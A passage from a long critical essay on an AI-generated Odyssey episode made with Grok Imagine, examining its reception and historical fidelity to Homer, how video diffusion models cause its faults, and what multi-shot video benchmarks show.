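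The comments show that some viewers disliked the episode for specific reasons and that at least a few saw promise in it, but they are too few to show how the audience divided. The press accounts include little or nothing from viewers on YouTube or Reddit, who might have been less caught up in the quarrel between Musk's admirers and his critics. They also include little or nothing from AI filmmakers, who could have said which faults were avoidable with the tools of October 2026.

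### The makers' answer

The makers have hardly answered the criticism. Quiroz-Gutierrez asked SpaceXAI and Wonder Studios for comment, and neither responded. Musk shared the episode with his followers, but the press reports include no reply from him to the complaints. Walker, the director, doesn't appear to have responded publicly either.

Wonder Studios' line about Homer not having Grok was part of its announcement, so it was not a response to the reviews. GeekTyrant called the line "a funny little statement", given that Homer had produced one of the most enduring stories in history without AI or a subscription to X.

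The "full breakdown" the makers offered was their best opportunity to answer their critics. As of 5 December, six weeks after the release, neither the Grok Imagine account nor Wonder Studios appears to have published one. They offered it only if people asked, and it is unknown how many did, so they haven't clearly broken a promise. They may also be saving the material for a later episode.

A detailed breakdown could settle several disputes about the episode. Comparing a list of prompts with the finished edit would show whether the hard cuts fall where the user cited in Fortune thought they did. The number of discarded clips would roughly indicate how often the tool failed, and script drafts would show whether a person or a language model wrote the lines that reviewers found stiff. If the makers gave the schedule and budget, critics could find a fairer comparison than Nolan's film.

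## The claim of historical accuracy, checked against Homer

Musk's post didn't name a period, so the claim that the episode is "historically accurate" is harder to check than the claim that it is "true to the art of Homer", which anyone can compare with the poem. Den of Geek's *Elon Musk’s AI Odyssey Redo Should Kill AI Movie Talk* puts the supposed Trojan War in the 13th or 12th century BC and the first written version of the poem in the 8th or 7th. A designer could defend dressing Odysseus for either period. Krajewski (2026), in *Elon Musk wygenerował własną Odyseję. "Historycznie poprawna" wersja do obejrzenia za darmo*, pointed out that the makers had not explained how they would guarantee accuracy.

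### What a myth can be accurate about

Alexander asked what a historically correct version of a poem with a Cyclops, sorceresses and Sirens would be, and Caldon made a similar joke. This is a good objection to the promise of historical accuracy, but it matters less for the first episode, which by all accounts has only people, ships and weapons, and no monsters yet.

*Would Grok's Odyssey be better than Nolan's?* (2026), an August column on the ancient world in The Spectator, answered Musk directly. Oral poets reworked the story for centuries, so the surviving poem mixes the politics, weapons and customs of several periods. The columnist concluded that the only accurate version would be a man in 8th-century dress reciting all of the roughly 12,000 lines in ancient Greek, accompanied by a stringed instrument.

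There may have been no real Trojan War for an adaptation to depict accurately. In the University at Buffalo's *Nolan’s Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer’s* (2026), the classicist Jackie Murray says that Troy was a real city that suffered several disasters, but that archaeologists have found no proof that Greeks destroyed it.

Tiffany Earley-Spadoni, an expert on the ancient Middle East, also thinks there was never a single original *Odyssey*, but she says in the University of Central Florida's *Song for the Ages* that the epic reflects real places, politics and migrations. Musk's promise would therefore make sense in a more modest form, with everything on screen coming from some century between the supposed war and the written poem.

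No classicist appears to have reviewed the episode. The scholars' comments in the press came over the summer and were mostly about Nolan's film.

### Where Homer starts the story

Homer's poem opens in the tenth year after the fall of Troy, when the nymph Calypso is keeping Odysseus on her island and suitors have taken over his house in Ithaca. A scholar interviewed in the University of Chicago's *Why we still care about the 'Odyssey'* says the poem opens with Odysseus choosing between immortality with Calypso and a mortal life. Alexander says it begins with the suitors. Homer spends most of the first four books on Telemachus and doesn't show Odysseus until the fifth.

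In Books 9 to 12, nearly a fifth of the poem, Odysseus tells the Phaeacians, who have taken him in, about his past, including the Cyclops, Circe and the Sirens. His account begins only on the day he sailed from Troy. The episode covers the years before that day.

In *Πανωλεθρία για την «Οδύσσεια» του Elon Musk με AI*, the Greek technology writer Amprazis (2026) complained that the episode shows events from the *Iliad* instead of the *Odyssey*. He is right that it isn't the *Odyssey*, but most of it isn't the *Iliad* either. The *Iliad* covers a few weeks in the last year of the war. The army gathers and lands at Troy long before that, and Homer mentions these events only in passing. The main source for these events was the *Cypria*, a lost epic that ancient readers knew as the prequel to the *Iliad*.

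The first seven minutes of the series include none of the events in Aristotle's summary of the *Odyssey*, though later instalments could still get to them. Jennifer Clarke Kosak, a classicist at Bowdoin College, quotes the summary in Porter (2026), *Overall, a Big Thumbs-up*. In it, a man is away from home for many years, alone and watched by the sea god Poseidon, while suitors waste his property and plot against his son. He comes home, reveals himself to some people and kills his enemies. Aristotle called everything else in the poem "episodes".

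The July clip was closer to the poem in this respect because its scene between Odysseus and Calypso comes from Book 5. According to Alexander, Nolan also starts in the middle of events, as Homer does.

Homer's choice of where to begin is part of the art that Musk promised to respect. The Roman poet Horace praised Homer for hurrying his audience into the middle of things instead of beginning the Trojan War with the egg from which Helen hatched. Odysseus tells his story only after the Phaeacian king sees him weeping and asks who he is, so the backstory answers a question his listeners already have.

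The makers gave up this advantage by going back to the start of the war. Viewers can't understand Odysseus's reluctance until they know why the Greeks are sailing, what they want from him and who Helen is. A narrator gives at least some of this background in the long voice-over that bored TechCrunch's reviewer. The early start made a narrator tempting, but an argument between Odysseus and the men who had come to fetch him could have explained much of the background.

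### Palamedes and the baby in the field

The episode almost certainly uses the story of Palamedes, the Greek who caught Odysseus trying to avoid the war. In the version by the Roman author Hyginus (*Fabulae* 95), Odysseus pretends to be mad and ploughs with a horse and an ox yoked together. Palamedes puts the infant Telemachus in front of the plough, and Odysseus stops pretending. In the Greek handbook attributed to Apollodorus (*Epitome* 3.7), Palamedes snatches the baby from Penelope's arms and draws his sword as if to kill him.

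The threat to Telemachus that Il Post mentions and the baby that Alexander saw on a muddy field both fit this story. Alexander also filed his review under the keyword "Palamedes". The field points to Hyginus's version, but none of the reviews mentions a plough or feigned madness. A viewer who doesn't know the trick would see a baby lying in the mud for no clear reason, which may be partly why the story seemed so disconnected.

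Homer never mentions Palamedes, but in Book 24 the ghost of Agamemnon, who led the Greek army, recalls how hard it was to persuade Odysseus to join the war. The baby is also in Homer. In Book 11, Agamemnon remembers that Penelope had an infant son when the men left.

Ancient writers also borrowed from other versions. Kosak says they relied on a core their audience would recognise and changed the details, sometimes radically. Sophocles wrote a play, now lost, about Odysseus's pretended madness. The Palamedes scene is therefore a reasonable choice for a film about Odysseus, but it doesn't show that the film is especially faithful to Homer.

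The handling of Penelope departs further from the poem. Il Post says she begins her web before the war. In Homer she starts it about sixteen years later and says it is a burial shroud for Odysseus's father. If the episode shows only ordinary weaving, it isn't a mistake, since Homer's queens often weave.

Homer also describes a farewell, which Penelope recalls in Book 18. Odysseus takes her by the hand, warns her he may not come back, and tells her to remarry once their son has grown a beard. In the episode, she tells him he has to go. Homer's version would have made a more affecting scene and set up the suitors' storyline.

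### Ships, weapons and clothes

Alexander's main historical complaint is that the ships are Viking ships, with round shields along the rails and a snake at the bow. Such ships date from about two thousand years after the Trojan War. But Nolan also used a Viking-style ship, the modern-built *Draken*. In *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey* (Migdol and Suaya, 2026), Claire Lyons, curator of antiquities at the Getty Villa, thought its tall bow and stern worked well enough to represent the merchant ships in Bronze Age art. The outline of the episode's ships is therefore forgivable, but the row of shields is harder to excuse because leaving it out should take no extra work.

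His objection that the episode shows eighteen ships instead of Odysseus's twelve is weaker. The *Iliad* lists more than a thousand ships in the whole Greek fleet, so eighteen is wrong only if they are all meant to belong to Odysseus.

Alexander also saw a bronze sword strike an iron shield, and swords that looked medieval. Homer's poems mention iron, including the axes in the archery contest near the end of the *Odyssey*, but his warriors carry shields of hide and bronze. If the shield is iron, it fits neither the period nor the poem. But Alexander could judge the metal only by its colour, and a grey surface might be meant to represent another material.

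Il Post noticed medieval tunics and late Roman cloaks. If it identified them correctly, these are the clearest failures, because they are later than any of the periods Homer mixes. Late Roman dress came roughly a thousand years after the poem was written down.

Homer describes Ithaca as a rugged island with plenty of rain, so mud and grey skies are defensible there, although Il Post thought the scenery looked more like Scotland than Greece and Alexander complained about the lack of sun. In Homer, a suitor also gives Penelope a pair of earrings, so the gold earring that Alexander thought came from a modern jeweller is at most wrong in style. The grey beard is a mistake, because Odysseus's beard turns dark when Athena, the goddess who protects him, restores his looks in Book 16, twenty years after he left for Troy.

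Critics made similar complaints about the July clip. Den of Geek listed Roman-style armour and brush-topped helmets among its errors. The armour may well be wrong, but crested helmets weren't only Roman. Lyons points to a sealstone from a grave at Pylos, carved between 1630 and 1440 BC, that shows a warrior grabbing his opponent by a bristling helmet crest. The headline of Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film* says that Odysseus appears to be wearing foam earplugs. In the poem, Odysseus is the only man aboard who listens to the Sirens, because his crew block their ears with wax.

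The Getty's experts were relaxed about such details in Nolan's film. Nicole Budrovich, a curatorial assistant there, said that Agamemnon's black armour looked more like Batman than the Bronze Age, but she liked it because it conveyed his power and cruelty. An inaccurate cloak in the episode could likewise be excused if it conveyed something about the man wearing it, but the reviewers don't describe any costume that does.

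### Why they speak English

Amprazis and a user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez both objected that the characters speak English. Characters do so in nearly every English-language film about the ancient world, including Nolan's, and audiences accept it as they accept a translated book. The objection is valid only against the claim that the episode is "historically accurate", not against the episode as a film.

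Even judged against the promise, it is hard to say which language the makers should have used. Homer's Greek is a poetic language that combines dialects and periods, and nobody used it for conversation. Greeks of the late Bronze Age spoke an earlier form, which survives mainly in palace records on clay tablets. Dialogue in Homer's Greek would be wrong for the time of the war, and a script in the earlier form would need much guesswork. Subtitled films in ancient languages are possible, though, as Mel Gibson showed with *The Passion of the Christ*, which is in Aramaic, Latin and Hebrew.

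Quiroz-Gutierrez reported another complaint, that the dialogue is in modern English. But archaic English would be no closer to Homer's Greek, and Nolan worked from Emily Wilson's translation, which is known for its plain contemporary language. A stronger objection is that Homer wrote verse full of long similes and repeated phrases, and the reviewers describe nothing like this in the episode.

### Helen, Sinon and the argument about casting

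Musk argued that Nolan's casting of a Black Helen broke the logic of the historical setting and that Nolan had put identity politics ahead of artistic integrity, thetimes.gr (2026) reported in February. He also accused Nolan of chasing awards, but that claim is about Nolan's motives and has no bearing on Homer.

A director who wanted to reconstruct Sparta in 1200 BC as closely as possible would probably not cast a Black actress as its queen. Homer also calls Helen "white-armed", but he uses the same word for the goddess Hera and several other women, so it is more a conventional compliment than a description of one person. In the poems Helen is a daughter of Zeus, and there is no historical record of her appearance to check a film against.

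Murray adds that earlier films filled the story with people who looked like Vikings rather than like the Mediterranean and African peoples in Homer's poem. She thinks Nolan's actors would look at home in the ancient Mediterranean. John Bucher, a mythologist on the Getty's panel, found the casting controversy funny because bards had no canon and each told the story differently.

Bucher's argument would also excuse most of what the episode does, including Palamedes and the early start. Critics who use it to defend Nolan can't consistently fault the episode for every departure from Homer, though they can still hold Musk to the standard he set for his own version.

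By that standard, his objection to Elliot Page as Sinon has little to do with Homer, because Sinon isn't in the *Odyssey*. Sinon is best known from Virgil's *Aeneid*, a Latin epic written about seven centuries later. Nolan took him from outside the poem, as the episode's makers seem to have done with Palamedes.

The poem doesn't support the episode's all-white cast either. In Book 19, Homer describes Eurybates, a herald who went to Troy with Odysseus, as round-shouldered, dark-skinned and curly-haired, and says that Odysseus valued him above his other companions. This description doesn't show where his family came from, but he would belong in an episode about the voyage to Troy.

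## How video models work, what tests measure, and which complaints follow

Characters freeze while listening, and accents change between scenes. Faults like these come from how Grok Imagine makes its clips, how people chose and joined them, or both. Researchers have documented some of the causes in other video models. The other causes are inferred, because neither xAI nor Wonder Studios has explained how the episode was made.

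### From a prompt to a finished scene

To create the moment when Odysseus slams the table, the makers would probably start with reference images, such as a portrait of Odysseus, another of the man he is arguing with, and a view of the room. These images help a video model keep a person or place looking the same across clips. According to xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), each image fixes one thing, such as a face or a location, and a user can supply up to seven per clip. The makers would then write a prompt describing the action, the camera movement and Odysseus's line.

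Most current video models make a clip by removing noise, a method called diffusion. In one common form of it, developers train the model by mixing a real clip, x, with random noise, n:

z = (1 − t)x + tn

Here t runs from 0, which leaves the clip untouched, to 1, which leaves only noise. The model receives the noisy clip z, the value of t and a description of the scene, and learns to estimate which part of z is noise. To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and repeats this estimate, often dozens of times, removing a little noise each time until the picture is clear. The prompt and the reference images guide every step. Different starting noise gives a different result from the same prompt, so makers can ask for several takes.

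Grok Imagine probably works this way, but xAI hasn't confirmed it. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* noted that the company had disclosed nothing about the technology behind version 1.0.

A diffusion model usually works on all the frames of a clip together, which helps it keep a beard the same length throughout. The next clip starts from new noise, and nothing carries over except what the makers supply, such as a prompt, reference images or the last frame of the previous clip. Grok Imagine can also extend an existing clip, which gives the model finished footage to continue from, according to Cloudflare's developer page *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*.

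According to xAI's June announcement, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), the model generates dialogue, sound effects and background noise in the same pass as the images. This should make a bang coincide with a fist hitting a table. It also means that if a take has a good face but a badly spoken line, another take will change both. The makers could keep the picture and record a new voice, but they would have to match it to the lips.

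Next, people choose among the takes. WinBuzzer's *xAI Releases Grok Imagine Video 1.5 for AI Video Creators* (2026) reports that the faster version of the model produces a six-second clip in about 25 seconds. At that speed, one person could generate more than 500 clips in four hours, but watching and comparing them would take far longer.

The editor then trims the chosen clips, puts them in order, evens out the colours and adds music or narration. Most of this work is the same as on any other film. An editor can cut away before a face starts to change, or leave out a shot, but can't use a reaction that nobody generated.

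### What the tool could do in October 2026

The release post didn't name a version of Grok Imagine. Quiroz-Gutierrez links the episode to the July update, but the studio was working with xAI and may have had a newer version.

| | Version 1.0, February 2026 | Version 1.5, June 2026 | Version 1.5 after the July update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip length | Up to 10 seconds in the apps, 15 for developers | Six seconds is typical of the fast version; one developer example requests 12 | The announcement gives no maximum |
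| Resolution | 720p | 720p | 1080p, but 720p with reference images |
| Starting material | Text, with optional images or video | An image, usually with a prompt | Text alone, one image, or up to seven reference images |
| Sound | Speech, effects and music | Speech, effects and background noise | The same, with optional voice references |

Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's documentation, recorded on 1 August that 1080p was available for clips made from text or from a single starting image. Clips that used reference images were limited to 720p. A 720p picture is 1,280 by 720 pixels, and a 1080p picture has two and a quarter times as many pixels. To get both a sharp picture and a constant face, the makers would have had to create a still with the right face and then animate it at 1080p.

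The July update also makes the shifting accents Alexander complained about harder to excuse. In its announcement, xAI promised the same face and voice in every scene if the user supplies a picture and a voice reference. According to Tech Dev Notes, developers could use at most three preset voices per clip and could not upload their own recordings, and access was limited to trusted partners in the United States. But a studio working with xAI was more likely than most users to have access.

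### Forty-two clips that have to match

The episode lasts about 420 seconds, so at 10 seconds a clip it needs at least 42 clips. Suppose each clip has a 95% chance of matching the look of the rest, and that one clip's success doesn't affect another's. The chance that all 42 match is

0.95⁴² ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. On average, two of the clips would look wrong.

The 95% is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real rate for Grok Imagine. Small changes in the rate make a large difference, and at about 98.4% the makers would have an even chance that every clip matched. The chance also depends on how many clips they need. At 95%, it would rise to 24% with 28 clips of 15 seconds each and fall to about 3% with 70 six-second clips.

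If the makers retry each failed clip once, the chance of getting a good take of any given clip rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. The chance of a complete set of 42 then rises to 90%, and allowing a third attempt raises it above 99%.

Cost would not have prevented retakes either. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking of video models, lists Grok Imagine 1.5 at $15 per minute of 1080p video. At that price, seven minutes would cost $105, and ten takes of everything $1,050. For a studio with investors, the larger expense is paying people who can tell a good take from a bad one. If the episode's joins are as visible as users said, either the real matching rate is far below 95% or the makers accepted clips that didn't match.

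The calculation also simplifies how clips fail. *GroundShot* (2026), which proposes a better order for generating shots, warns that a poor early picture of a character gives later shots a weak reference, so clips that depend on the same picture may go wrong together. If each clip starts from the last frame of the one before, small changes can add up until a character's face is noticeably different. Only shots with the same place or people need to match closely, so a cut from the battlefield at Troy to Telemachus at home can hide a change of light or colour.

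Retakes fix faults visible within one clip, such as a hand with six fingers. They help much less with timing, reactions and the build-up of a scene, because these depend on the clips before and after.

Suppose, for example, that the quarrel over going to war took six clips, and for each one the makers asked for an angry Odysseus and kept the most forceful take. Each choice would be reasonable, but the scene would start at its angriest and couldn't build. TechCrunch's reviewer complained of one bearded face after another shouting a line, which this method would produce. A script of mainly shouted lines would too, so the complaint alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

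### What probably caused each complaint

Visible joins between shots have the best-documented cause. An early way to make a video with several shots was to create a still for each shot and then animate the stills separately. *FilmWeaver* (2025) says that segments made independently often don't match visually. *Better Call CineCrew* (2026) says the typical faults between clips are characters whose appearance drifts and props that appear from nowhere.

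*CaT-Movie* (2026) compares a new system for long videos with HoloCine, a rival that generates shots in batches, and finds that HoloCine was worse at keeping characters the same from one batch to another. When two shots came from different HoloCine batches, the new system scored 22 points higher on character consistency, with a margin of error from 12 to 33 points. When both shots came from the same batch, the two systems were practically level.

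This supports the X user who thought the hard cuts showed where one prompt ended and another began, and comparing the cuts could test that idea. If Grok Imagine put several shots into some clips, cuts within a clip should look smoother than cuts between clips, and a continuous scene should have a rougher cut at least every 15 seconds or so. If all the cuts look equally rough, the problem is more likely to be the editing or shot planning.

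Frozen listeners have a different cause. The sound of speech largely determines how the speaker's lips move, but a listener could plausibly respond to it with a frown, a nod or a glance away. *UniLS* (2025), a paper on animating faces in conversation, reports that several earlier methods produced only brief, isolated reactions from listeners. *GLARE* (2026) describes a newer system that concentrates on clear reactions such as nodding and smiling. Its stated limitations include subtle changes of gaze and the slight head and body movements that make a person look alive. The system also handles only one speaker at a time.

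Alexander's description of people who wait for their cue without moving an eyebrow fits these limitations closely. But both papers are about specialised face-animation systems, and neither tested Grok Imagine, so the link to the episode is an inference. The makers could also have partly fixed the problem by writing the listener's reaction into the prompt or generating it as a separate shot.

Stiff speech probably has several causes. An actor decides how to say a line partly from how the other actor has just spoken. If the two lines come from separate clips, the model generates the reply without the sound of the line before it, unless the makers supply it. Weak writing, such as the cry of "vengeance!", adds to the problem.

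In February, TechSpot found that Grok Imagine still had difficulty matching lips to speech in xAI's own demonstration clips. xAI said in June that version 1.5 had clearer and better-synchronised speech. The episode's makers may still have distrusted the lip-syncing, which would explain why so much of the dialogue plays over shots of the backs of heads.

The most likely explanation for weak wide shots is a lack of detail. If a rower's head is one thirtieth of the frame's height, it is 24 pixels tall at 720p. Many video models also generate a compressed version of the picture, commonly reduced by a factor of eight in each direction, which would leave the head about three cells tall. This is a guess about the episode, because xAI hasn't published how its model compresses images.

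The table gives a likely cause for these complaints and several others. "Documented" means that researchers found the problem in other video models, not that anyone traced it in the episode.

| Complaint | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause | What the makers could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible joins | Clips generated separately | Documented | Use reference images, retakes and tighter editing |
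| Frozen listeners | Reactions are hard to generate, and prompts may describe only the speaker | Documented for face animation | Prompt for reactions or generate separate shots of them |
| Stiff speech | Lines generated apart from each other, and weak writing | Partly documented | Rewrite the lines or record actors |
| Weak wide shots | Too little detail for small figures | Inferred | Use 1080p or fewer distant figures |
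| Changing accents | A new voice in each clip | Documented | Use voice references |
| Ships moving with still oars | Poor handling of objects that act on each other | Documented | Reject the shot |
| Characters hard to tell apart | Similar prompts and costumes, and no names in the dialogue | Inferred | Vary the faces and have characters use names |
| Long narration | Script | A choice by the makers | Cut it or turn it into dialogue |
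| Slow pace and thin story | Script and editing | Mostly a choice by the makers | Tell fewer events in more detail |

Technical limits may also have influenced the script. Off-screen narration doesn't need lip-syncing, and a montage of short shots needs less consistency than a long conversation, so a team that knew the tool's weaknesses had good reasons to write a narrated montage. But these limits would explain the form better than the content, since a narrator can speak for 20 seconds instead of two minutes and can make the audience want to know what happens next.

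### Where Grok Imagine ranks on short clips

Grok Imagine has done well in preference rankings, which are league tables of models built from people's choices between two clips. Both clips come from the same prompt or starting image, and the voters don't know which model made which. The site then calculates an Elo score for each model, as chess federations do for players. Under the usual formula, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of its comparisons:

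1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Version 1.0 entered Artificial Analysis's rankings in first place for clips made from text and for clips made from an image. On LM Arena, a similar site now called Arena, it came fourth for clips made from text and first for clips made from an image, but only by 1,400 points to 1,395.

Competitors soon overtook Grok Imagine. Arena (2026) ranked xAI sixth for text-to-video on 6 March and eighth on 12 May, though its score fell by only one point, from 1,358 to 1,357. Over the same period, models from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba took the top two places with scores above 1,430.

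Sound may have been a particular weakness. In a version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from about May, the first Grok Imagine model ranked 11th when voters heard the sound and fourth when they didn't. Part of the difference is due to the two lists not containing exactly the same models, but it still fits the reviews of the episode, which had more complaints about speech than scenery.

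Version 1.5 helped the tool stay competitive. It ranked fourth for silent clips made from an image in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from around August. In the later ranking, which includes models released in October, it is ninth of 23 for clips with sound, with a score of 1,067 against 1,140 for the leader, MiniMax H3. With that gap, voters should prefer the leader's clip about 60% of the time, so using the best available model would probably have made the episode's individual shots only somewhat better.

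These rankings measure which of two clips people prefer. Voters don't see the shots before or after a clip, or whether the same prompt would give Odysseus a different face if it were run again. Spectacle helps a clip win, so a model can win thousands of comparisons without showing that it can make a convincing quiet scene.

### What tests with several shots found

Researchers have been developing tests for these other abilities. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "superficial faithfulness", such as sharp images that roughly match the prompt, from "intrinsic faithfulness", which includes plausible physics, common sense and human movement. Its test has 18 measures in five categories and is harder than the one it replaced, but it scores one clip at a time, so it can't show whether a character's face stays the same after a cut.

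*MSVBench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 systems on 20 stories, with a script for every shot and reference images for the characters. Human raters scored the results out of five. Google's Veo 3.1 had the best average, with 4.29 for visual quality and 4.51 for following the story, but only 3.68 for consistency. OpenAI's Sora 2 showed the same pattern, with 4.22, 4.45 and 3.56. Several reviewers found a similar contrast in the episode, between attractive pictures and a sequence that doesn't hold together as well.

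The same test automatically scored how objects respond to each other, for example in a collision, and both leading systems scored below three out of five. An oar pulling against water is this kind of interaction, so Alexander's motionless oars would not be surprising in a video from any of the systems tested.

Shi and colleagues also call reference images a "double-edged sword". They compared two versions of Wan 2.2, a model from Alibaba. Human raters scored the version that started from a picture higher for consistency (2.86 to 2.15), but it scored lower on an automatic measure of plausible movement (3.44 to 3.86). A still image sets a person's appearance but doesn't show how deep the scene is or how the person is about to move. Grok Imagine's text-to-video also pairs image generation with animation, so the approach that keeps faces steadier may also cause some of the episode's stiffness,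 though nobody has tested this on the episode.

That test leaves out sound, which is central to a larger one, *MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026). *MSAVBench* tested 19 systems, not including Grok Imagine, on 286 scripts with an average of 7.7 shots and a maximum of 15. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall score, 75.9 out of 100. The four other commercial systems in the main comparison scored between 71 and 72.3.

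Speech was poor even among these leaders. The best commercial system had a word error rate of 0.49, meaning the wrong, missing and extra words totaled about half the number of words in the script. Scores for keeping a speaker's voice the same between shots ranged from 0.52 to 0.67 on a 0-to-1 scale. Accents that change from scene to scene are therefore a common fault in the field, and Grok Imagine is probably not the only tool that would have produced them.

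Longer scripts were harder, though not always by much. Seedance fell from 77.7 on scripts with up to four shots to 76.0 on those with 11 to 15. Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, fell from 73.5 to 70.0. One pairing of a free long-video model with separate dubbing software fell from 66.1 to 41.6. Fifteen shots is far fewer than the 140 or more that Alexander's account of the cutting implies, so the test is limited evidence of how models perform over seven minutes.

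Wei and colleagues conclude that adding sound after the picture is inadequate for complicated scenes with many cuts. Their result is less relevant to a studio that could hire actors, because they dubbed with HunyuanFoley, which mainly generates sound effects. Its trouble with dialogue doesn't show how well a human performance would have worked.

The scores also show that a preference ranking reveals little about a longer video. Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse were tied for first place in Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking with sound, more than 110 points ahead of every version of Kling 3.0. With that lead, voters should choose HappyHorse over Kling in about two out of three comparisons. But when the models had to tell a story in several shots, HappyHorse finished four points behind Seedance and slightly behind Kling.

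*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring acting and editing. It took about 1,000 sequences of human characters from existing videos, with five shots each on average, and had video models make new versions. It scored these on 16 measures, each from 0 to 1. Seedance was again the best overall. It scored 0.98 for visual fidelity, but 0.67 for keeping a character's identity, 0.66 for matching the rhythm of the cuts to the story and 0.62 for the development of emotion. It scored only 0.56 for coherent facial movement, a measure that penalises both sudden jumps and static expressions.

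ShotStream, a free model, scored slightly higher on visuals, at 0.99, but lower on facial movement, at 0.39, so better-looking frames evidently don't guarantee better acting. The facial scores need some caution because software assigned them, and it agreed with human experts on which of two sequences was better in only about 65% of cases, the weakest agreement among the measures for which the paper's main text gives figures. Even so, the low facial scores match reviewers' complaint that faces don't respond properly to what is happening.

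Only one of these studies seems to include xAI's model. In *MTAVG-Bench 2.0*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned well-known film scenes into prompts and checked the resulting dialogue scenes for 45 kinds of failure. They list one generator as "Grok Video 3", which doesn't match xAI's version numbers. The paper came out in May, before the general release of version 1.5, so they probably tested an older model than the one used for the episode.

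Grok had the best automatic score of the six generators for pleasant-sounding audio. Its lip-synchronisation score was 0.68, compared with 1.12 for Veo 3.1. People checking for failures in acting, atmosphere and camera work found relatively high rates for Grok in several categories. Li and colleagues think it tends to produce clean, attractive speech that doesn't fit its surroundings. Caldon's complaint about over-enunciated speech is similar, as a king arguing in a crowded camp shouldn't sound like a narrator in a studio. The dataset includes only clips with clear faults, so the study is better for identifying Grok's weaknesses than for estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

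None of these tests measures how far AI video is from human-made film. Shi, Wei, Wang and their colleagues include no human-made film in their main results, so a score of 76 doesn't mean a video is 76% as good as a film with actors. Wang and colleagues could easily have scored the existing videos their test sequences came from as a baseline, since many were professionally edited. Those originals might well have scored less than 1, because directors sometimes break the rules of editing on purpose.

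The tests also miss some of what people disliked about the episode. *MSBench* (2026) points out that several earlier tests had no explicit measure of when a shot changes or what kind of transition joins it to the next, which are the things the X user complained about. *FilmWorld* (2026) notes that earlier tests of video models left out fidelity to the book, so its new test, which uses 15 novels, includes scores for it. The episode has no such score, and a high one wouldn't show that the dialogue was worth listening to.

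### How much planning and revision help

Better shot planning, by people or software, closes some of the gap. In Wei and colleagues' test, the free model LTX-2.3 scored 64.4 when it made each shot from text alone and the researchers joined the results. When each shot started from a storyboard picture, the same model scored 72.6, higher than four of the five commercial systems. The storyboard method is probably the closest match to how the episode's makers worked, and the result shows that preparing the shots can matter as much as choosing the model.

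A detailed shooting script helps too. *The Script is All You Need* (2026) compared videos made from plain dialogue with videos made from the same dialogue after software had added instructions for each shot, such as where people stand and when they move. The added instructions raised the average human rating from 3.7 to 4.2 out of five, with no change to the video models. Because the story and the lines were the same, this is evidence about the episode's staging and pace, not about whether its dialogue could have been less wooden.

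Professional editors judge AI video by similar standards. For *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video*, Law, Li and Narechania (2026) asked six editors to criticise 70 AI-made advertisements and sorted their comments into six areas, including the progress of the story, continuity between shots, and rhythm. They also found that advertisements of this type use shorter shots than films do, and often have a mood instead of a plot. If Alexander is right that no shot in the episode lasts longer than three seconds, the makers edited it with the rhythm of an advertisement, although the story needed scenes.

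The simplest remedy was to show a draft to an audience. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality*, a study from June 2026, reports that 20 students, parents and teachers at a high school screening rated two versions of an AI film. They gave the unrevised version an average of 2.4 out of five, and 4.1 to one revised through repeated rounds of feedback. They found the revised film easier to follow, though they still noticed inconsistencies in the dialogue and in the characters' looks. The audience was small and saw both versions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, 20 viewers who didn't know Homer could have told the episode's makers within seven minutes that they couldn't name the characters.

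## How other AI-made films and series were received

Few other AI productions are similar enough to the episode for a fair comparison, but some pleased viewers. If the episode's faults came mainly from video models, other AI productions should have drawn similar complaints. Productions without its script or Musk's involvement should have done better if either of those was the cause.

### The July clip

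Musk promoted the July clip, but Digital Camera World credited it to an X user called Heavy Pulp and presumed it was a showcase for Grok rather than part of the promised film. The clip runs about three minutes and shows Calypso, the Sirens, the god Hermes and a ship being rowed.

Critics easily found mistakes. Gizmodo's *@Grok, Can All the Money in the World Buy Good Taste?* (2026) printed a frame of Odysseus with an orange foam earplug. It also pointed out that the rowers behind him aren't holding their oars, which don't touch the water. Digital Camera World also noted a medieval-looking sword and a shot in which water runs over Odysseus's back against the movement of the sea.

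RedShark News' *Elon Musk claims Grok will make a 'historically accurate' Odyssey* called the clip "poor even by AI movie-making standards" and joked that it was unclear which way the rowers were heading. Rowers normally sit with their backs to the bow, so the joke is weaker than it sounds, and an oar that nobody is holding is a clearer error.

The Bulwark's *The Thoughtlessness of AI Filmmaking* argues that once one choice in a film looks arbitrary, a critic is ready to believe that almost all of them are. Viewers might wonder what a strange prop means in a film with a costume department, but in an AI clip they assume that nobody noticed it.

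By October the complaints were mostly about acting, pace and story. Some of this change probably reflects better tools, but a maker could get the same result from the same tool by rejecting more takes, because retakes fix an error such as an earplug far more easily than a character who never reacts while listening.

The two videos also had different makers, and the studio may have used a newer version of Grok Imagine. Some faults hardly changed, though. Gizmodo described an "eerie, stilted quality" in the July dialogue, and reviewers heard much the same three months later. The oars were still wrong too. Nobody held them in the July video, and Alexander said they didn't move in the October one.

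More careful selection is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the difference, though a better tool would also have produced fewer faulty takes. If Heavy Pulp shared the July clip's prompts, someone could test this by running them through the October version and counting the faulty takes.

### "On This Day… 1776"

*On This Day… 1776*, a series of short dramas about the American Revolution, is the well-known AI production most similar to the episode. Darren Aronofsky, who directed *Black Swan* and *The Whale*, produced it through his AI studio, Primordial Soup, with Time Studios. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, supplied technology, and the software company Salesforce also backed the series.

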